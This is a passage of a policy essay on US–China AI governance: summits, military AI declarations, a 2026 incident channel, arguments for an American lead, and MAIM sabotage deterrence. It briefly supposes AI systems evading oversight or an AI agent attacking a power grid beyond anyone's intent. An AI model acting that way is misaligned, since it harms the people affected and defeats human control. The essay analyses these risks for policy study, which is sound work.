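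The United States and Britain both refused to sign, for different reasons. Vance was worried about too much regulation, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. American rivalry with China does not explain everything that the statement left out, because the French organisers had broadened the agenda in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office.

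India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and concentrated on access and development. Britain and the United States both signed the declaration this time, as did China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation and told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration endorsed secure and trustworthy AI in general terms and all its commitments were voluntary, which is probably why the United States could still sign it.

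### The military meetings

Military AI has had its own series of conferences, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea held the first in The Hague in February 2023 without inviting Russia. Nearly sixty governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action.

American officials used the occasion to publish a political declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy. More than fifty states have since joined, but China and Russia have not. Participating states promise to test their systems and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. This is about as close as the military texts come to addressing loss of control. The first version also included a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the United States removed it before opening the declaration for endorsement that November.

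The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, restored the nuclear pledge in a longer blueprint. Sixty-one countries endorsed it, including the United States but not China. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy (*U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*). Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, nevertheless spoke in favour of "human-centered" military AI. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, thought governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to be bound by them while their adversaries were not.

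Getting states to agree on definitions has been as hard as getting them to sign. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, a committee of the United Nations General Assembly voted 164 to five for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense, an American defence news site, reported that the United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained. China has long been able to favour a ban because it counts a weapon as autonomous only if nobody can oversee it or shut it off after launch, and hardly any army would want such a weapon.

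### China's proposals and the United Nations

China offered a different frame just before Bletchley. On 18 October 2023, the day after the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called on governments to keep AI under human control, give developing countries a larger voice and work through the United Nations. It also opposed ideological blocs and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back, a fairly plain reference to American export controls.

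For a few months in 2024, the United States and China supported each other's AI proposals at the United Nations. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity in July. Neither resolution dealt with military AI, and the General Assembly adopted both without a vote.

That cooperation did not last. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. The following month, the UN General Assembly agreed to create a panel of forty scientists and a regular dialogue on AI governance. When it appointed the scientists in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries,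 mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

These proposals show that governments could have treated AI mainly as a matter of development and common rules. They are weaker evidence that China would accept limits on itself, since none of them provides for inspections. A realist would expect the country with less access to advanced chips to favour institutions in which every state has a vote, and to describe export controls as illegitimate. A realist would also expect the leading country to avoid constraints on itself, which is roughly the American position. Chinese writers use the race frame too. Asia Times describes state media and commentators who attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand.

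### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The Chinese account was vaguer than the American one, according to *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023). The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. The foreign ministry department that handles relations with North America led the Chinese one.

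Geopolitechs inferred from each side's choice of officials that Beijing saw AI as another subject that could steady the relationship, as climate change had been, while Washington wanted specialists to discuss safety risks. Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* that both governments called the talks constructive. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides reached no agreement.

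When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). They also promised to develop military AI prudently. China's account contained the same commitments. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes the year of "grinding diplomacy" behind the agreement.

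Jake Sullivan told reporters that nobody had feared an imminent handover of nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The pledge therefore only made each side give up an option it had no plans to use, but it may still reassure a rival, as the National Security Commission on AI had hoped. The larger weakness is that neither government defined human control, so an officer who approved a machine's recommendation in ten seconds would arguably satisfy the wording.

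The Geneva channel lapsed when the Trump administration took office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, written before the talks resumed in 2026, calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol to stop non-state actors from obtaining powerful models. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue. Their accounts of the whole summit differed in a similar way. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu observed that Washington advertised deals while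 Beijing advertised a doctrine, and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

The first session took place in September as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The National Security Commission on AI had recommended keeping such talks separate. Tying them to trade exposes them to disputes about tariffs. But the trade negotiators were already in their eighth round, whereas the Geneva delegations had met once.

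By then, AI safety had become a subject of public argument in both countries. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence, and the heads of several AI companies had asked for stricter regulation. Trump called such fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China compete. Chinese leaders and state media called Dario Amodei's warnings fearmongering to help the United States, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The race frame was unhelpful here because each government treated warnings about the technology as a manoeuvre by the other side.

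The rhetoric softened, and during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September the two leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Each government published its own list of results. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), provides for the dialogue to cover "risks and benefits related to AI", with another exchange in November. The American text is almost identical, but gives the date as "by November" and the subject as "super intelligence", or SI.

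The dialogue's name uses Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about machines far more capable than people. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". China also listed a plan for the two countries' armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Neither list mentions loss of control. In the meeting itself, Xi spoke of guarding against "the misuse or malicious use of AI", which is a different problem. Misuse may also be easier to start with, since both governments fear terrorists and criminals and neither has to admit a fault in its own systems. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommended starting with misuse. Its *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully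 Held* describes unofficial talks at which experts from both countries did discuss loss of control and worked on a common understanding of what the term means.

Officials soon disagreed about where the dialogue might lead. Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The day that article appeared, Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed further talks with Washington but insisted that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026).

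### The incident channel and the Cold War hotline

Some commentators compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The original was a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow installed in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the link to explain that aircraft taking off near the Soviet fleet were going to help an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked.

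A less famous 1971 agreement is a closer model. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war.

The AI channel borrows the idea that a rival may mistake an accident for an attack. If an AI agent broke into another country's power grid, the victim might have only hours to decide whether it was working for a government, working for criminals, or pursuing its task in a way that nobody intended. Tsinghua CISS warned that such incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". A quick message between the two governments could help, because neither wants a war over a malfunction.

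But the victim has to believe the message, and a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The sender would need to offer something more convincing, such as technical records or help stopping the agent. Those could reveal how the sender's systems work and where they fail. A government worried about relative gains may therefore be most tempted to keep quiet about the failures its rival most needs to know about.

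AI incidents are also harder to detect than nuclear ones. Governments control their own nuclear weapons, and a nuclear explosion is difficult to miss. Private companies run most advanced AI systems, and a system that is evading oversight may give few outward signs, so a government may have no warning to pass on. If people have lost control of a system, a message might allow the other country to disconnect some of its own networks, but it will not give anyone the means to shut the system down. The channel also does not limit what either country builds.

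In a crisis, one government may also refuse to answer the other's call. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, so that officials know each other and share definitions before a crisis. They also recommend that the two sides review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea.

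China cancelled meetings under that agreement in August 2022 to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends putting the channel in civilian agencies for this sort of reason, and the episode supports that advice. The paper also recommends that clearly hostile acts by states be handled outside the channel. The channel would then deal with ambiguous cases, where it would be most valuable but its messages would also be hardest to believe.

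The governments have not yet published a design of either kind. Stan found no definition of an incident in the American fact sheet. Eight weeks after the agreement, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Shenzhen

In prepared remarks on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their next meeting to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

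Three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The United States also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Zeng (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked about the agreement on 16 November, objected to drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive circles. Xi had made much the same argument in October 2023, after an earlier round of chip controls.

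The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Yang and Wang's longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. The report uses the American term only there. But in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warns that regulation could hamper innovation.

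The strongest claim about the meeting came only from the American side. A day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to involve humans in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Neither Chinese account mentions such an agreement. Xi's words about human control concern AI in general and could refer to loss of control, to keeping the technology under the state's direction, or to both.

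| Meeting | Written record | What officials added |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments: humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Sullivan: no handover to AI was imminent |
| Washington, September 2026 | Both governments: a dialogue and an incident channel | Bessent, in November: exchanges on testing models before release |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Chinese government: Xi's call to keep AI under human control | Bessent: human involvement in military decisions |

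Bessent also described the military understanding in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", which would seem to rule out existing air defences that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved. The second rule is far weaker, because a commander could order an operation and leave every later choice of target to machines.

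In the same interview, Bessent argued that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Reaching an understanding with China is compatible with trying to stay ahead of it, since arms control is meant for rivals. But arms control needs terms that both sides recognise, and by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). By early December, neither had announced any exchange of testing methods or any use of the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

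## The case for keeping a lead over China

Scott Bessent made a brief version of the argument for primacy when he told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Others have made it at length. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published one of the best-known versions, *The Free World Must Prevail*, in June 2024 as part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has been developing another since later that year. Both men expect AI to surpass people at most cognitive work within a few years, and both argue for staying ahead partly because they worry that people could lose control of AI.

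### Power, mistrust and the safest course

They first claim that superintelligence would confer more power than almost any earlier technology. Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons twenty to thirty years more advanced and won the ground war in a hundred hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner reasons that if automated researchers made a century of military progress in less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

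But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent, by finding submarines and mobile launchers and by mass-producing interceptors. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), isn't sure that deterrents would fail, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on them. He also suggests that one country might take over another through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. Amodei's argument is harder to refute, but mainly because it requires only that disaster be possible, which is weak support for a policy with such serious drawbacks.

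The argument also holds that nobody can guarantee China's restraint. Aschenbrenner contrasts AI with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a government that cheated by building more would have gained little. If a lead of a few months on superintelligence were decisive, a government that broke an AI agreement would win outright. Amodei sees no way to enforce a halt to AI development and expects authoritarian governments to continue if democratic ones stopped.

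Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend, and argues from their record and the power they would hold. Chhabra (2025), who had moved from the White House to Anthropic, was more certain in Senate testimony. He said Beijing wanted "run-the-table dominance" and had no interest in coexistence.

If AI could give one state a decisive advantage and a rival's restraint is uncertain, the safest course is to stay ahead. This argument is very close to offensive realism, except that Mearsheimer thought no state could dominate the whole world, largely because projecting power across oceans is so hard. Superintelligence might remove that limit. Tinnirello's chapter *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* links the theory to AI and global hegemony, and Rendall and colleagues cite it for the idea that a state with a decisive advantage could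 turn anarchy into hierarchy. An offensive realist would value the top position in that hierarchy above all else, because the state holding it would no longer have to fear the others.

Realist theory implies that Chinese leaders should also seek a lead in AI, and Aschenbrenner expects them to race in earnest once they understand the stakes. He and Amodei, unlike Mearsheimer, trust democracies with the power of advanced AI far more than dictatorships.

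### How a lead could buy safety

Aschenbrenner's more original claim is that a lead helps with alignment. He expects an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly build more capable successors. He thinks developers might need to pause for six months during it, or move much of their computing power from making systems more capable to making them controllable. In his view, developers with a two-month lead would be too afraid of China to do either, but with a two-year lead they could "cash in" part of it to do so.

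Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have Washington offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up the bomb.

Amodei's version relies on a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Tegmark, who criticizes the idea in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, says RAND used the word too. Under Amodei's June 2026 proposal, members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend each other and renounce AI-powered repression. Other countries could join if they met the same standards,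 and he hopes all of them eventually will.

Amodei describes the time gained as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully, and he calls this path "compatible with a realist view of geopolitics". He thinks the buffer can last a few years at most, because China will learn to make its own advanced chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a target lead of 12 to 24 months and estimates that the United States was "at least several months" ahead at the time. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so restrictions on them would also help its business, though it has asked for binding rules on itself too.

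### What a six-month lead buys

If an American laboratory with a six-month lead over its Chinese rival stops and the rival carries on, the two will be level in six months.

The laboratory could instead slow to half the rival's speed. The rival would then take twelve months to catch up, but the laboratory would do only six months' worth of work in that time, so it would still end up six months behind its original schedule. More generally, if the laboratory works at a fraction *s* of the rival's speed, its lead lasts 6/(1 − *s*) months. The delay is (1 − *s*) times that, which is six months for any such fraction.

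| Circumstances | Longest pause the leader can afford |
|---|---|
| The rival keeps its pace | 6 months |
| The leader wants to stay at least two months ahead | 4 months |
| The rival steals or copies half of the missing work | 3 months |
| The rival steals the finished model | None |
| New chip controls halve the rival's pace | 12 months |

Advocates of a lead over China care a lot about security and chips. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories and steal their key algorithms, or even a finished model. If China then took fewer precautions than the American laboratories, it could overtake them.

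According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories copy American models without breaking in, by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts on American AI services and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic calls these distillation attacks. Chinese laboratories also get restricted chips through smugglers. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Other Chinese companies have trained models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which the Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026.

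The example also treats the United States as a single laboratory. An American company that paused for six months would probably fall behind another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. Amodei wants to solve this by law. Independent testers would examine the most capable models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a release. The American companies could then all use the lead without falling behind one another.

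### Two meanings of winning

Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note, but he did not explain what winning would involve. Rhodium Group, a research firm, thinks that none of the governments and companies in the race has a clear idea. American officials have used "winning" in two senses. One is reaching AGI first, in which case the United States should keep its best chips away from China. The other is getting the world to rely on American chips, models and cloud services, which the industry calls the American technology stack. In that case, American companies should sell as much as they can.

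The two goals fit together if American companies sell to everyone except China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, mostly took this approach. It called for exporting complete packages of American AI to allies and partners, and for stricter enforcement of chip controls on adversaries. Anthropic supports both policies. The goals conflict when the customer is Chinese, and the administration has changed course several times on such sales.

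Nvidia designed the H20, a relatively weak AI chip, to comply with the controls that followed the original restrictions of 2022. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence to sell it to China, which effectively stopped sales. It reversed that decision in July, about a week before it published the Action Plan, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and few orders followed.

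The H200 is a much more powerful chip. Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications case by case, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

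By July more Chinese buyers had licences, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries were still negligible because of scrutiny in Washington and Beijing. Nvidia's sales of the H200 and related chips to China then rose quickly, reaching $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, reported that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections.

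On 17 November, the day after the Commerce Department announced its new restrictions, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them. She gave no reason. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke more generally of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

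There is a serious case for selling chips to China. If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei loses customers and the money it would have spent on developing better chips, while Nvidia earns more to spend on developing its own. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until that month, said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". China's dependence on American chips might also give Washington some leverage, although Washington would lose most of it by using it.

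Amodei compares selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He argues that China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, so selling it chips only helps it in the meantime. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If so, selling China 4 per cent of Nvidia's output would provide as much computing power as everything Huawei makes that year. A tariff on the sales would raise revenue but would not reduce China's relative gain.

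Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the chips suggests that Lutnick's plan to make them dependent was unlikely to work. It is also a problem for the view that the next few years will decide everything, because a government that believed this would probably buy every chip it could get, unless it feared dependence on its rival more than falling behind.

### Kreps on speed and uncertainty

A separate argument favours moving fast whether or not the United States is ahead. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes it in an essay in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. She compares it with the years from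 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps also expects AGI to help once it exists. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret sanctions or a blockade, for example, and rivals that ran similar simulations might form similar expectations. She acknowledges that these systems could make mistakes and that leaders might trust them too much.

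Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to see roughly what each other's systems can do, from published test results and the amount of computing power they use. It therefore supports speed more than primacy. She wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure and warns against treating it as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the laboratories could hide much of the information her argument relies on.

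The Cold War comparison does not fully support her argument either. Nuclear technology kept advancing after 1962, but satellites allowed each side to watch the other, and submarines gave each a force that could survive an attack. Those changes probably did more for stability than how quickly the weapons had arrived. In the same collection, Brundage argues that speed is dangerous in itself because competitors cut corners on safety.

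### Would the leader spend its lead?

A country with a lead in AI may never choose to use it to pause development. Estimates of a rival's progress are unreliable, so leaders would not know whether they could pause for six months or only two. They would also have won support for the race by warning that a small lag could mean permanent defeat, and it would be hard to tell the same public that a long pause was now safe. Offensive realism also predicts that a state would hold on to any lead it had.

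Aschenbrenner replies that the alternative is worse, since in a close race nobody could risk being careful at all. He is right that a lead makes a pause easier, but whoever holds the lead might still not pause. Amodei is more open about this difficulty. He wrote in January 2026 that AI was so profitable that even simple safety measures were struggling to pass. By June he saw more willingness to act and welcomed an executive order from Trump that gave the government a somewhat larger role. A law requiring a pause when specified warning signs appeared would be the strongest answer to the objection, because nobody would then have to decide during a crisis.

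### Theft, sabotage and the promised deal

China might also end the lead by stealing the technology or attacking the data centres it runs on. Aschenbrenner warned in June 2024 that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months without much tighter security. Two years later Amodei was still calling for strong security standards and regular tests of companies' defences, so the protection the argument depends on was not yet fully in place.

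Aschenbrenner accepts that countries falling behind would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computers before its lead became permanent. He hopes his deal would calm them, but he would offer it only once an American victory was clear, and the temptation to attack would be greatest before then. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that could break it with little fear of retaliation, which realists of either kind would advise against.

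Anthropic argues that the United States will have the most influence over Chinese AI safety when it is far ahead. A large lead may give it more bargaining power, but a country that is far behind may also suspect that the proposed safety rules are meant to keep it behind.

### Freedom at home

A monopoly on superintelligence could threaten freedom in the country that holds it. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects that Amodei's entente would give the American military enormous power under a president it regards as an imperialist. Amodei accepts that there is a danger, and his list of those who might use AI to seize power puts democracies that are competitive in AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party. Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, but a handful of officials with an army of drones might not need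 anyone else's cooperation.

He replies that democracies should arm themselves but accept strict limits. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. In his June essay he also proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and perhaps giving judges a way to switch off those used abroad. People facing government legal action would have a right to AI advice as good as the government's own.

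Amodei adds that a balance of power would not necessarily protect freedom either. If several countries had equally powerful AI, none could conquer the others, but each government could still repress its own people. This is a reasonable objection to relying on a balance, but it doesn't make limits on the leading country any easier to enact. Amodei himself notes that Congress can take several years to act, while he expects extremely powerful AI within a year or two if current trends continue.

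## The case for a balance of power backed by deterrence

Aschenbrenner acknowledged that a country falling behind in AI might attack the leader's data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a policy on that danger. It argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, and it proposes using the threat of sabotage to deter every country from trying.

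Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. Eric Schmidt had chaired the commission that called for winning the AI era. He still wanted the United States to compete, but he and his co-authors opposed the kind of Manhattan Project for AGI that another commission had recommended four months earlier. They expected rivals to attack such a project rather than accept the result.

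Their strategy has three parts. Deterrence would stop any great power from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence. Nonproliferation would keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, much as governments guard the materials for nuclear weapons. Competitiveness would have the United States make more of its own chips and use AI widely in its economy and armed forces. The strategy is close to Waltz's defensive realism because it lets the country be strong, perhaps even the strongest, as long as the country does not seek a lead that would leave its rivals helpless.

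### How MAIM would work

The deterrence part is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It starts from the danger that one country's superintelligence would pose to others. If the country kept control of the system, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. If it lost control, the system could endanger everyone, including the country's allies. Rivals would therefore fear the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that promises would not help, since Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

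Rivals would also have to notice the project in time. Hendrycks and Khoja think they could, because the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily hide them underground. Security at most laboratories is also lax enough for foreign spies to follow the research. Rivals would mainly look for an "intelligence recursion", the fully automated AI research that Aschenbrenner also expects. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to interrupt it.

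The response would escalate in stages, starting with espionage and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply would come next, followed by missile strikes on the data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures would give the other government a chance to back down, and each further step would show it how seriously its rival took the matter.

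A government that expects all this has less reason to begin, because it could spend a fortune on a project that its rivals wreck before completion, and might also end up at war. Since each side can make the same threat, Hendrycks and his co-authors expect neither to attempt a monopoly, though both would keep developing less threatening kinds of AI. They want governments to make this arrangement more stable by discussing their red lines, agreeing to inspections and not fortifying their data centres so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

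They argue both that states will behave this way and that they should, so critics have had to address the two claims separately. A government might well sabotage its rival's laboratories without the result being stable or desirable.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation.

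| Condition for deterrence | Nuclear weapons | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Visible capability | Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch | Rivals can see a data centre but not what its models can do |
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, which may arrive by degrees |
| Credible threat | The victim of a nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating | A country at peace has to attack first and risk a war |
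| Assured effect | Surviving missiles would devastate the attacker | Sabotage may only delay the project |

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* uses a longer list of seven conditions. They judge that MAIM clearly lacks four, including a way to tell who carried out an attack, and they are unsure about the other three. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr raises a more basic objection, arguing that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape the consequences, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes that work. Schelling had made a similar point in favouring measures that protected each side's retaliatory forces.

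Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the nuclear parallel mainly as a teaching aid. MAIM relies on pre-emption, so it needs neither a force that can survive attack nor proof of who was responsible. This deals with two of the seven conditions. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran is an awkward example. Unlike China, it had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an American attack. The United States also had to use force against Iran, so the threat of force had evidently not been enough.

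The nuclear analogy can be useful even where it fits AI poorly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many of their lessons came from the differences between nuclear weapons and AI. It also describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that uses deterrence in nearly the opposite way from MAIM. They suggested that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate against attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

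### Why the red line moves

A state's red line depends heavily on what its leaders believe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose they rate the harm of domination by a rival at 100 and the harm of a war at 200. If they think striking the rival's data centres has a one-in-ten chance of starting that war, the expected harm from escalation is 20. If a strike would certainly end the danger of domination, the state should strike once the expected harm from domination exceeds 20, so its red line is a 20 per cent chance of rival dominance.

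| What the state believes | Chance of rival dominance at which it strikes |
|---|---|
| The original estimates | 20% |
| Domination would cost 200 | 10% |
| Domination would cost only 40 | 50% |
| A strike carries a one-in-five chance of war | 40% |
| A strike has only an even chance of working | 40% |

The leading country cannot see these beliefs, so it doesn't know which row it is in. Nor can anyone measure the chance of dominance. Suppose that chance rises by two percentage points a month, and the rival's intelligence service may estimate it up to ten points too high or too low. The service could report 20 per cent when the true figure is anywhere from 10 to 30, so an attack triggered by that report could come at any time in a ten-month period.

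Fast progress makes this worse. If automated research might lift the chance from 15 per cent to 60 within weeks, a state that waits for 20 per cent may miss its opportunity, so it has reason to strike earlier, on weaker evidence. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller feared this sort of pressure when they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr repeats in his later essay.

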